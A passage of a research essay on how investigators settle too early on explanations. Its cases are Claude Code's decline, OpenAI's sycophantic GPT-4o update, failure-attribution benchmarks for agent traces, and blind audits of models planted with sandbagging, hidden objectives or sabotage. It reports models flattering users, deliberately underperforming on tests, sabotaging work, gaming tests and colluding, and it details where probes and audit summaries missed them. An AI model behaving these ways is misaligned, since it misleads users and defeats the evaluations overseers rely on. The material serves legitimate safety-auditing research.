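| 1 to 5 March | Under 2% | 560 characters |
| From 12 March | All | 600 characters |

Nearly all of the fall in reasoning length came before Anthropic hid any of the reasoning, and the length barely changed afterwards. These figures fit the accusation that the company cut reasoning first and hid it later, but not the summary's claim that the hiding coincided precisely with the decline in quality.

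The report also tested whether Claude thought less when the servers were busy. If so, there should have been more reasoning outside working hours, but after the change there was 18% less. The report acknowledged that this went against the hypothesis but still concluded that reasoning depended on server load, partly because the gap between the best and worst hours had grown from 2.6-fold to 8.8-fold. However, the best hour, 1 a.m., had only 13 blocks of reasoning, and without the two hours that had 50 blocks or fewer, the gap is 2.6-fold again. A column for disconfirming evidence could fail in the same way if people label the contrary evidence properly but don't let it change their conclusion.

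Some of the other measures are weak as well. A script that caught Claude making excuses or stopping early fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. Vanik built the script because he had started to see this behaviour, so unless he also ran it on the older logs, the earlier zero may only mean that nobody was counting. Reads per edit also fell by about 70%, from 21.8 in the first week of data, which had only three days in it, to 6.3 in the second. This drop was as large as the decline described in the report, but it happened while Vanik considered the model good. The number may depend heavily on the kind of work he was doing.

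His work did change in early March, when he went from running one to three sessions at a time to five to ten or more, across ten projects. The report mentions this to explain his rising costs but doesn't address whether it could have affected quality. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks* suggested that so many agents writing so much code might have produced code too tangled for any model to maintain. Another commenter pointed to an independent tracker that showed no decline.

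### The company's replies

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts on Hacker News as bcherny, answered on 6 April. He said that hiding the reasoning affected only the display, and he offered two explanations for the February decline. On 9 February Anthropic had introduced adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to think on each turn, and in early March it had lowered the default effort. The effort change came too late to explain the fall that Vanik had measured by late February. Cherny told users how to change both settings, and Anthropic closed the complaint on GitHub.

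Users replied that they had the same trouble at high effort. Cherny asked for examples, and one user sent several session IDs. After reading five transcripts, Cherny wrote that every request had used high effort, "so this isn't the effort default". He had noticed that Claude did no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, and that the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He now suspected adaptive thinking and suggested turning it off. Some people said this helped a lot, but the user who had sent the session IDs tried it and still got poor results.

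Cherny responded to disconfirming evidence as he should have. He asked for cases that might contradict him, read them and dropped his explanation for those sessions about five hours after first posting it. But he announced this in a comment on Hacker News, while the complaint on GitHub stayed closed with his original explanation attached. One reader asked why he had not updated it, since most people with the problem would never see the comment. Another defended him, saying he had only just received the new evidence and others should check it first. Marking the GitHub complaint "under review" would have met both concerns. A shared record could have helped by keeping the evidence with the explanation it contradicted.

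A similar problem may have affected the investigation into usage limits. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude Code's usage drain comes down to peak-hour caps* reports that Anthropic first blamed tighter limits at busy times and longer sessions. On 12 April, Cherny replied to a complaint by cmaster11 (2026), *Pro Max 5x quota exhausted in 1.5 hours despite moderate usage*. He blamed the usage consumed when people return to a long session after more than an hour away, along with heavy use of plugins and background agents. He said the team had ruled out adaptive thinking, "other kinds of harness regressions" and faults in the model. Eleven days later, Anthropic attributed the reports of fast-draining limits to the caching bug, a fault in the harness.

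The company had fixed that bug two days before Cherny's comment. He may have meant that nothing else was wrong once the fix was out, or the people working on usage limits may not have made the connection. Normal cache expiry and the bug would both make usage jump after an hour's break. Checking later requests would distinguish them, because an expired cache raises usage only for the first request after the break, while the bug raised it for every request.

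Laurenzo and Vanik were right that Claude Code had got worse and that reduced reasoning was part of the problem. Anthropic confirmed the lower default effort, and the caching bug affected the last week of their logs. Their theory that the company was secretly rationing reasoning remains unproven, and their evidence for it was poor. Cherny was right about the default effort, but the caching bug was still active when he first replied and he didn't mention it. Neither side has explained why Claude's reads per edit had fallen to 2.8 by the week of 16 February, before any of the three confirmed causes, which date from March or April. Adaptive thinking arrived at about the right time to be a cause, but Anthropic's postmortem doesn't mention it.

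### OpenAI in 2025: testers who felt something was off

The evidence against OpenAI's update to GPT-4o was available before the launch. The company released the update in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday, 27 April, it was clear that the model had become sycophantic. It tried too hard to please, flattering people and encouraging their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began to restore the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

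OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked the update before launch. The update did well in automated tests. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group the new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Some of the experienced staff whom OpenAI asks to talk to each new model said this one felt slightly off. They did not call it sycophantic, and some were more worried about changes in its tone and style. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

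The company therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because a few testers had a bad feeling about it. It launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The people who made the decision had considered the testers' concerns and overruled them. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to overrule the testers on the basis of the automated tests and the A/B test.

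The A/B result was weaker evidence of an improvement than it looked. People like a better model, but they also tend to like one that flatters them, so good scores were likely either way and the likelihood ratio was close to 1. Suppose an experienced tester would find the model slightly off 60% of the time if it was sycophantic and 20% of the time if it was simply better. One such comment would then triple the odds of a problem. Someone who had thought an improvement nine times as likely as a problem should then have thought it only three times as likely, which leaves a 25% chance of a problem. That is a large risk for a product that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used every week, especially when the company could have tested for flattery first.

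The training had a similar weakness. Among other changes, the update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra reward signal, a score used in training to steer the model toward preferred answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably increased it further because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's A/B tests also measured thumbs-up ratings, so they were likely to count some of the flattery encouraged in training as an improvement.

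Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company's early assessment was that the changes may have contributed to the problem in combination. OpenAI undid all of them at once by restoring the old version. This was right for users, but it could not show which change had mattered most.

A shared record might have helped before the decision. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the model. If somebody had written "it flatters people" as a possible explanation for the testers' unease, they might have connected these concerns and asked for a specific test. When the managers made the decision, though, they needed a rule about how much the testers' opinion should count. OpenAI has since said it will block a launch over concerns of this kind even when the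 A/B test looks good, and it has started adding sycophancy tests to its launch checks.

### What company accounts leave out

The postmortems describe the causes that the companies confirmed. They include little about which explanations engineers tried first, how confident they were or when they changed their minds. Readers would need that information to judge whether the engineers converged too early. For example, Cherny publicly suspected adaptive thinking and asked colleagues to investigate it, but the postmortem does not mention that anyone had considered it.

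Hindsight also makes the right clue look more obvious than it was. Readers of Anthropic's account know that the load-balancing change of 29 August mattered. The engineers may have had dozens of other changes to consider that week, but the company doesn't say how many. It also doesn't list the times when complaints rose just after a change that turned out to be harmless.

The companies also have reasons to prefer some explanations to others. Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had made Claude worse to save money. The company denied this in both postmortems. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also described computing power as an industry-wide constraint and was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. This doesn't show that the denial is false, but outsiders can't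 check it. The companies are easier to believe when they admit to something embarrassing, such as removing a workaround too soon or overruling their own testers.

Nolan also describes how Anthropic first implied that nothing was wrong, then defended the changes as improvements for users, and finally admitted three mistakes. A software executive pointed out to LeadDev that the admission came about seven weeks after the first change. The company told Nolan that it had documented the technical causes "in full". Users quoted by InfoQ (2026) disagreed, because the postmortem did not address their complaint that Claude Code was handing more work to Haiku, a cheaper model.

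Outside measurements don't settle the matter either. Nolan cites a security firm that measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. She also cites another firm, Veracode, which found security flaws in 52% of coding tasks by Opus 4.7, compared with 51% for the much older Opus 4.1. Veracode's figures may show that Claude writes insecure code, but they aren't evidence of a recent decline.

An official explanation can also make outsiders stop investigating. *Thinking Depth Regression* had earlier discussed an analysis in which another user, Sean Swanson, examined 119,866 requests. He found that around 6 March, Claude Code began using a cache that expired after five minutes instead of an hour. An Anthropic employee had confirmed that this change was intentional. After the postmortem, the blogger decided that the caching bug had caused what Swanson measured. But Anthropic introduced that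 bug on 26 March, nearly three weeks after the change in Swanson's data.

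## Experts who label the step at which AI agents failed

Research on failure attribution sometimes records what each expert believed before the group agreed, which company postmortems seldom do. Failure attribution means naming the component and the step in a trace that caused a task to fail. Most of this research is about teams of AI agents, which are language models that use tools and send each other messages. One agent might plan the work while another searches the web and a third writes code. Their traces can run to dozens of steps, and a mistake near the beginning may not show until the end.

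Experts read traces of failed agent runs and name the step that caused the failure. Researchers then use the experts' labels as an answer key to test whether AI models can do the same job. If the experts settled on one step too early, a model that gives a different but equally good answer will be marked wrong.

### Decisive errors

Much of the later work takes its definition from Who&When, a benchmark of failed traces published in 2025. A decisive error is a step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Suppose someone replaces the action at step *t* with a correct one and lets the agents carry on from there. Then

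decisive errors = all steps *t* where the corrected run succeeds

cause = the earliest of them

Suppose the company with the broken coding assistant asks a team of agents for the average number of complaints per day from Monday to Friday. The true numbers are 12, 18, 21, 24 and 75, so the answer should be 30.

| Step | Agent | What it does | Would correcting this step fix the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
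| 1 | Planner | Asks for the daily numbers | Nothing to correct |
| 2 | Reader | Opens last week's file, notices the date and closes it | No |
| 3 | Reader | Opens the right file but copies Friday's 75 as 57 | Yes |
| 4 | Calculator | Averages the numbers it was given and gets 26.4 | Nothing to correct |
| 5 | Checker | Should compare the numbers with the file, but approves them without opening it | Yes |
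| 6 | Planner | Reports 26.4 | Nothing to correct |

Step 2 is a harmless mistake. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, complain that existing methods often pick out such minor mistakes and miss the decisive error. Steps 3 and 5 are both decisive, because a checker that opened the file would have found the wrong number and sent it back. Under the Who&When rule, step 3 is the cause and the reader is to blame. The company might still learn more from step 5, since a checker that opens files would catch other copying mistakes too.

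Other researchers use different rules. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for the step at which failure becomes inevitable. They don't count a mistake as decisive while a later component is still supposed to catch it, so they would choose step 5. *SearchAuditor* (2026) instructs its judges to name the step where the agents first took the wrong path, since almost any failed run could have been rescued later. That would be step 3. Two experts could therefore agree about everything that happened in this trace and still name different steps.

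The Who&When definition also assumes that one correction is enough. If the reader had miscopied Monday's number in a separate step, correcting either number alone would still give a wrong average, so neither mistake would be decisive. Likewise, neither the new prompt nor the new router would be decisive if the assistant kept failing until the engineers had fixed both.

Under the "inevitable" rule, many failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed customer-service runs and found that only 66 contained an action that made the goal unreachable. In most of the others, the agent stopped while it could still have succeeded, and the convention was to label the point where it stopped. Always naming the last step, without reading the run, was therefore right 67% to 96% of the time on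 the runs they studied, but it did little better than chance on failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replay.

### Three experts and one label

The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failures, labelled by three experts. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, so they discussed the difficult cases until they all agreed. The benchmark lists only one agent and one step for each failure, so a researcher who uses it can't tell which labels the experts had to discuss.

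Chen and colleagues also had three experts discuss their labels until they agreed, but reported how well the labels matched before the discussion. The labels scored 0.72 for the component at fault and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper describes dividing the traces evenly among the experts, so it isn't clear how many traces these scores cover. *TrajAudit* (2026), which used two annotators and traces from coding agents, reports 0.78 for the step on a similar scale.

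MP-Bench, a benchmark released in March 2026, kept the disagreements among its expert labelers. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) hired three experts with at least five years' experience in AI to label the same 289 traces independently. They went through every step, marked the ones that had contributed to the failure, and wrote down why and what the agent should have done instead. The work took each expert about 115 hours.

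| Experts who marked the step | Share of all steps that anyone marked |
|---|---|
| All three | 16.2% |
| Two | 27.8% |
| One | 56.1% |

These figures imply that when one expert marked a step, a given other expert had also marked it about 48% of the time. One of the paper's examples shows how experts can disagree. An expert who thinks the agents should have started with a web search will see a mistake when they start by writing code, while another expert considers that a good start.

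The experts for the two benchmarks answered different questions, though. Those for MP-Bench could mark any number of steps, so a strict expert would mark many small faults that a lenient one would let pass. They might have agreed much more often if each had been required to name only the step that mattered most.

### Did discussion remove error or information?

There is a good case that discussion removed errors. An MP-Bench expert spent about half an hour on a typical longer trace, which averaged 33 steps, and anyone can miss a wrong number in that much text. If a colleague points it out and everyone then agrees, the earlier disagreement came from an oversight, and there is no reason to preserve it. Discussion also makes experts apply the same rule. Oversights or differences in strictness probably explain some of the 56% of steps that only one MP-Bench expert marked. The paper treats these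 cases as differences in perspective but doesn't test whether correcting those steps would have helped.

One could just as easily argue that discussion removed information. In the complaints example, one expert might name step 3 and another step 5, and both would have found a real opportunity to prevent the failure. If they have to agree on one step, the record loses the other and the reasons for choosing it. They may also agree for poor reasons, as the like-minded teams did in the battleship experiment.

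Who&When's traces contain what the agents wrote but not everything they were given to read. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of its cases a developer could not reliably identify the cause from such traces. Discussion among the experts can't supply the missing information, so even a unanimous label in such a case is a guess. Nobody has shown that these are the same cases as the 15% to 30% of labels that the experts were unsure about.

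Rerunning a trace with the disputed step corrected can show who was right. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used this method to test 13 AI models instead of human experts. They collected 62 failures from agents that handled refunds, product recalls and stock for a simulated online shop. Each model read a failed run, chose one step and wrote a replacement action. The researchers restored the shop to its state just before that step, substituted the new action, and let the original agent finish the job five times. For comparison, they also restarted the agent five times from the same point with its original action.

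In the case where the models disagreed most, the agent had failed to send a customer a correct email about compensation.

| Models | Step | Correction | Successes out of 5 | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 43 | Send a different email | 4 or 5 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34 | Look up an order | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 34 | Look up a different order | 1 | 0 |
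| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | Refund a different amount | 0 | 3 |

This disagreement seems to include both mistakes and useful information. Changing the refund did not help and may have done harm, so a discussion that ruled out step 42 would have improved the answer. The two models that looked up the first order at step 34 may have found a second way to prevent the failure, although with so few runs, three successes against none could be luck. If looking up the order does prevent the failure, step 34 is the cause under the Who&When rule because it came earlier, but a vote would have chosen step 43 by nine to four.

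Across all 62 failures, corrections at the step most other models had chosen raised the success rate by an average of 48 percentage points, compared with 30 points for corrections at other steps. The majority's choice was therefore a useful guide, but correcting the steps chosen by a minority also helped substantially. The gap may overstate the value of the majority's choice, since models probably agree more often on failures that are easy to repair.

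### AI models as attributors

In early tests, models usually failed to name the right step. According to Naagarajan and Streif, Who&When reported that models named it in 25.5% of cases in one part of the benchmark and 8.8% in the other. *AgenTracer* reported that the leading reasoning models of the time were generally less than 10% accurate. It reported better results from a much smaller model trained for the task, on failures that its researchers had labelled by rerunning traces and inserting faults.

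An answer in those tests counted as correct only if it matched the single label. Instead, In and colleagues ran each model three times, kept all the answers, and ranked the steps by how many runs had named them. They compared this ranking with one based on how many experts had marked each step. Their score gives the most weight to the top of the list and equals 1 when the two rankings match perfectly.

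| Source of the ranking | Longer traces (average 33 steps) | Shorter traces (average 8 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three runs | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, ten runs | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Best mix of three models, one run each | 0.50 | 0.82 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best single model in the three-run test, but all four three-model mixes tested did better. One answer from each of three models was slightly better than ten answers from any one of them. Different models disagreed more than repeated runs of the same model did, which is probably why mixing them helped. But the improvements are small, and the paper gives no margins of error for them.

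The paper concludes that models looked bad at attribution mainly because earlier benchmarks were too rigid. This is only partly convincing. The new score is more forgiving, since even random guesses get 0.31 on short traces, and it still measures agreement with experts rather than whether a correction works.

The benefit of fuller traces is clearer. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures from three systems and recorded each component's instructions, context and output. A diagnosing agent built on GPT-4o, by then an old model, identified the right step in 17% of cases when it saw only the outputs and in 30% when it saw the full record. Its accuracy in identifying the component at fault rose from 54% to 66%. Letting it also rerun the system from a suspected step and watch the next three steps added less, raising its step accuracy to 33%, or about six more traces out of 220.

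The model had particular trouble finding early mistakes. In one of the three systems, it found 52% of the decisive errors in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. The paper suggests that late mistakes often have visible symptoms nearby, while a bad plan can look reasonable until much later. Engineers have a similar problem when a change on Monday causes a surge in complaints on Friday.

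Current models are much better at this, at least when tested on repairing the failure. The best of the 13 in Canale and Soulis's experiment, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 percentage points and the weakest by 32. No two models differed by a statistically significant amount after correction for multiple comparisons. Scoring agreement instead would also have changed the ranking, since GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model, in 87% of cases, but came eighth at repairing failures.

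The same study gives a reason to keep more than one diagnosis. Grok 4.7's corrections led to success in 56% of reruns. Choosing the best of the 13 models' corrections for each failure would have raised this to 72%. That figure is somewhat optimistic because it depends on choosing after seeing the results, but a team that can rerun its failures can do that. Relying on a single answer from one model is also risky, because GPT-6 Luna chose a different step in about a quarter of the failures when it diagnosed them a second time.

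### Anchoring on the first explanation

AI models that diagnose faults can also settle on an explanation too early. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available models alerts from two cloud systems and asked what had gone wrong. GPT-5 then checked 3,073 of the resulting traces for 16 kinds of faulty reasoning. One was anchoring, defined as fixing on one hypothesis too early and neglecting the alternatives, which is close to premature convergence in a team. Another was failing to drop a claim after later evidence contradicted it.

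These were among the clearest signs of a wrong diagnosis. When either was present, the models were at least 45% less likely to identify the fault correctly. A difficult fault could lead a model both to keep its first hypothesis and to get the answer wrong, so this doesn't prove that anchoring caused the mistakes. GPT-5 may also have been more likely to label a diagnosis as anchoring when it looked wrong. The models were also fairly weak. Even the best one had the correct fault among its top three guesses only 36% of the time on the easier system.

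Newer models show a related weakness when they search for information. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), ten models saw a page of search results that included one document supporting a wrong answer and one supporting the right answer. The researchers changed only which of the two came first. For nine of the models, putting the wrong document first made them more likely to adopt the wrong answer, by between 8 and 66 percentage points. When the models received all the documents in full at the start, the researchers detected an effect of order in only one model. The two conditions also differed in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best. It would still be sensible to give an agent diagnosing a failure all the evidence at once, such as Tuesday's complaints together with Friday's, instead of letting it start with whichever log it opens first.

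Extra reasoning may reduce the problem. *DERELAB* (2026) tested how models revise beliefs that conflict with new evidence, and found confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. One model had almost none on one type of reasoning when allowed to think at length first. The tasks were logic puzzles rather than failed traces.

Models may also be biased towards one kind of cause. *Verifying the Verifiers* compared models with human experts at judging whether a coding agent had failed through its own fault or because the task was defective. The best model, which could run code and tests, agreed with the experts almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.83 against 0.93, where 1 is perfect). Weaker models too often attributed failures to the task. A team that uses several copies of one such model would get the same wrong answer several times, and might mistake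 this for confirmation.

### What a rerun can settle

Someone who only reads a finished trace can't tell whether a step caused the failure or just came before it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, therefore argue that researchers shouldn't claim that something earlier in a run caused a failure unless they have changed it and run the agent again, or used a method already checked against such reruns. The annotators for *TrajAudit* did rerun the agent, rewriting the step they had blamed and resuming from there. *Who&When Pro* instead created 12,326 failures by replaying the beginning of successful runs and then inserting a mistake, so the cause was known without asking an expert. Inserted mistakes may be easier to spot than the ones agents make by themselves, though.

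A rerun can succeed even if the correction made no difference. When Canale and Soulis restarted agents at random steps without correcting anything, 28% of the runs succeeded. An engineer who corrects a step and sees one rerun succeed should therefore also rerun the task several times with the original action, to see how often it succeeds without the correction. Even a correction that reliably works may only compensate for an earlier mistake, as the checker would have done in the complaints example. Reruns can show that correcting either step 3 or step 5 would have prevented the failure, but choosing between them still depends on the rule.

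Finding mistakes that matter only in combination takes more reruns, because correcting them one at a time doesn't reveal their effect. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) presents a method for dividing responsibility among several steps, but validates it only on artificial cases.

It can also be hard to restore a run to exactly where it was. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, and restored each one five times. The five copies always behaved identically, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had omitted the random number generator's position, and the differences disappeared once the researchers included it. None of the differences changed whether the task succeeded, so checking only the final results would have missed the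 problem.

Runs of real coding tasks are harder to replay exactly. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), 80 of 111 runs replayed exactly. The others usually diverged because a command had printed something that changes every time, such as a random token, and the researchers excluded them. An engineer investigating a real incident may not be able to exclude it, but can still restart the run many times with the correction and many times without it and compare the success rates, provided that restored runs succeed about as often as uninterrupted runs.

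## Blind audits of models with a planted behaviour

In a blind audit, one group plants a behaviour in a model or leaves the model alone, and a second group examines it without being told which. The organisers know the right answer, so they can mark the second group's conclusion right or wrong, which nobody can do in most real investigations. This makes blind audits the nearest thing in AI to the serial-killer task.

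In 2025 Anthropic had four teams investigate a model with a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the scoring used to train it. Three of the teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). The team that failed had no access to the training data, so it may have reasoned as well as the others but had less evidence.

### Two culprits among five models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder audit, run mainly by the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means hiding one's true ability in a test, which matters because governments and companies use tests to decide whether a model is dangerous. A red team prepared the models, and a blue team had to identify which ones were sandbagging and on which tasks.

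The blue team practised on five simple models, two of which were sandbagging. In 40 person-hours, it identified one of the two, gave the other a 49% chance of sandbagging, and raised no false alarms.

The final game had five new models, again with two sandbaggers. This time some of the models had odd habits that didn't affect their scores, such as overusing double negatives. The blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes to look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 hours when it could also train the models, but it got no feedback between the two stages.

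| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on one task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The team was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would have got two and a half right on average. The team probably exaggerated its probabilities, because it could win only by giving every sandbagger at least 90% and every benign model at most 50%. But after the first phase it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

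The team already had good evidence against that conclusion. Cedar's probe scores were high on many tasks, and more consistently high than any other model's. The team noticed this but relied mostly on its experiments with prompts. It had some reason to distrust the probes, because double negatives set them off in Baobab and Oak, and its own checks had shown that they didn't work properly on Oak. The rules also banned arguments that compared one suspect model with another, so the team couldn't argue that Cedar stood out.

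The team had seen the probe results and decided not to trust them, much as OpenAI's managers had overruled their testers. A shared record would have kept the results visible, but the team also needed a way to find out whether the probes worked on Cedar. Analysis after the game suggested that looking more closely at which words activated the probes would have justified somewhat more confidence in them.

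### False alarms and a misleading test

Yew was in effect a copy of the small model that the blue team had as a trusted comparison, disguised as a larger one. The team expected Yew to be more capable than the trusted model and grew suspicious when it wasn't. For example, the team noted that Yew repeated commands that had already failed, which a weak model might well do. On all four tasks where the team had to judge Yew, its score was within four percentage points of the trusted model's. The similar scores should have suggested the right explanation, but the rules forbade the team to work out which model each suspect was based on.

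The experiments with prompts also caused false alarms. The team expected a sandbagger's scores to jump under the right prompt, but benign models improved too, sometimes after prompts that had nothing to do with the task. An AI tool that read the transcripts flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on a science test as suspicious. It suggested that Baobab might be aiming for a score that looked neither too weak nor too strong, but almost any middling score would fit that theory.

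The team's treatment of Oak is the most useful example for designing a shared record. In the first phase, the team was right that Oak was sandbagging, but partly for the wrong reason. It was 92% sure, wrongly, that Oak was sandbagging on a set of reasoning problems, and 75% sure about the hacking exercises, where Oak was sandbagging. In the second phase, the team trained Oak on examples from other tasks, saw no improvement on the hacking exercises, and took this as a sign that Oak was benign.

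But a model that sandbags on only one kind of task could easily give the same result. The test was evidence against broad sandbagging, but it provided almost no evidence about narrow sandbagging, for which the likelihood ratio was close to 1. Entering "no improvement after training" in the record as evidence against "Oak is sandbagging" would have repeated the mistake. The record would have needed separate entries for broad and narrow sandbagging.

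The team ran out of time for the right test. After the game, the researchers ran it by training Oak on one correct hacking example, and Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. The team hadn't trained Yew, which is why its probability stayed at 95%. A record of the tests still to run on each model would have made that gap obvious, though the team may have known about it and had no time left.

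More time would not have resolved everything. The team continued to suspect Baobab because it improved by ten points on the science test after training, even though the trusted model had gained ten points on a different test. Taylor and colleagues also warn that finding a sandbagger with hindsight is poor evidence that the blue team could have found it during the game.

A developer doesn't always have to identify which model is sandbagging. According to the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, training a sandbagging model on a single example from the test restored its full performance every time. A developer could therefore train every model this way before testing it, just as the engineers with the broken coding assistant could restore Wednesday's model before they knew the cause.

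### How the blue team divided the work

The blue team divided its work by method. One member led the transcript reading and the prompts, another the probes and a third the training, each with help from colleagues. The paper's main text doesn't mention a shared list of hypotheses or when each member reached a conclusion. It reports what the team believed at the end of each phase, so readers can tell that the team was wrong but not whether it converged prematurely.

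Dividing the work this way separates conflicting evidence about the same model. The person who runs the probes knows the best evidence that Cedar has the planted behaviour, while the person who tries the prompts knows why it appears not to. A record with one page per model would put the two side by side. The team could also have assigned each model to a member who would argue against whatever the others currently believed about it.

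### When a summary loses the evidence

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a more successful audit. Three of the five models sometimes sabotaged work for Anthropic and had not been trained to hide it. An AI agent tested the models in about 2,100 conversations. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then studied the results for up to two hours and judged all five models correctly.

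The agent's report identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations nearly always flagged the sabotage, but for the other two models this evidence was missing from the overall summary and barely affected the average scores. A few bad cases among thousands hardly change an average, as happened in the early weeks of Anthropic's routing fault. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

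The researcher was also careful with a benign model that had given a clearly false report in one conversation. He looked for more examples of sabotage, couldn't confirm any, and kept his estimate below 50%. The audit was fairly easy, and it involved only one expert, so it doesn't show how a team would have handled the same evidence. It does suggest that someone should read the worst conversations as well as the summary.

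### AI agents as auditors

Researchers can have AI agents repeat an audit as often as they like, because each run starts without the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that attempted the same audit as the four human teams. The agent succeeded 13% of the time and tended to fixate on early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

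This is encouraging for a shared record, but some of the gain probably came from having more attempts. If four agents work independently and each has a 13% chance of success, there is a 43% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.87⁴). The right answer must still be identified among the wrong ones, and combining the findings may have helped with that. The agents also explored separately before their results were pooled, unlike a team that shares a document from the start.

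Sheshadri and colleagues tested agents on a much larger scale. Their benchmark, AuditBench, has 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring one country's interests. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

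| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second AI model that wrote varied openings for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Summaries of another agent's conversations with the target | 30.9% |
| A tool meant to make the target's answers more honest | 22.3% |

The summaries are the closest thing here to a colleague's notes. Agents that read them questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them. Half of those that read them used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the target wanted to preserve itself, which agents without summaries almost never raised. The summaries helped with some behaviours, such as a habit of giving in to users, which agents found in 41 of 64 runs with summaries and 17 without. But agents found a bias about animal welfare in only 37 runs with summaries, compared with 60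 without. The agents with summaries looked where somebody else had already looked, as did the Dutch crime analysts who knew the investigators' theory.

The honesty tool did more harm because it often made models report faults they didn't have, and the agents wasted time on these false leads.

Agents also failed to use evidence they already had. One target became wildly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. Another target cheated on programming problems by writing code only to pass the tests. One tool pointed to programming competitions, yet the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right one. A column for disconfirming evidence can't help much with thinking of the right hypothesis.

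Stronger models would probably do better, but they may have their own biases. *How good are slop-vestigators?* describes a test in which agents repeated a real investigation into a swarm of OpenAI agents that had colluded through a message board on a wiki. The best agents recovered up to 51% of the investigation's findings. OpenAI's models were less likely than others to suggest that the swarm came from inside an AI company, even when the researchers altered the data so that it seemed to come from Anthropic. A simple bias in favour of OpenAI is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a team that used only these models could still overlook the possibility that a swarm came from inside an AI company.

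### The same audit, with and without a record

None of these exercises compared teams that kept a shared record with teams that didn't. Human auditors can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, and Anthropic considers it nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for statistically meaningful results. That view may be too pessimistic, since EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* describes a contest in July 2026 in which 19 teams spent a month building lie detectors for AI. But a comparison that split 19 teams into two groups could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise in the success rate from 30% to nearly 90%.

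The comparison would be far easier to run with agents. AuditBench involved 896 runs for each set of tools, enough to detect a difference of about six percentage points if the runs were independent. Takahara and Mizoguchi (*Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, 2026) have already built a suitable record, in which an agent explicitly enters its hypotheses, tests and changes of mind. They tried it on research problems in materials science, where more capable models made fuller use of it.

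AuditBench would need some changes first. All of its models have something to hide, so it can't measure false accusations, and ten guesses let an agent avoid committing itself. A better test would include benign models and ask for probabilities at regular intervals, to show when an agent settled on an answer and whether it later moved. It should also reward honest probabilities, for instance by averaging the squared errors:

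score = average of (stated probability − truth)², where truth is 1 for a sandbagger and 0 for a benign model

Lower scores are better on this measure. Taylor and colleagues' blue team improved from 0.63 to 0.45 between the two phases, but it would have scored 0.25 by answering 50% for every model.

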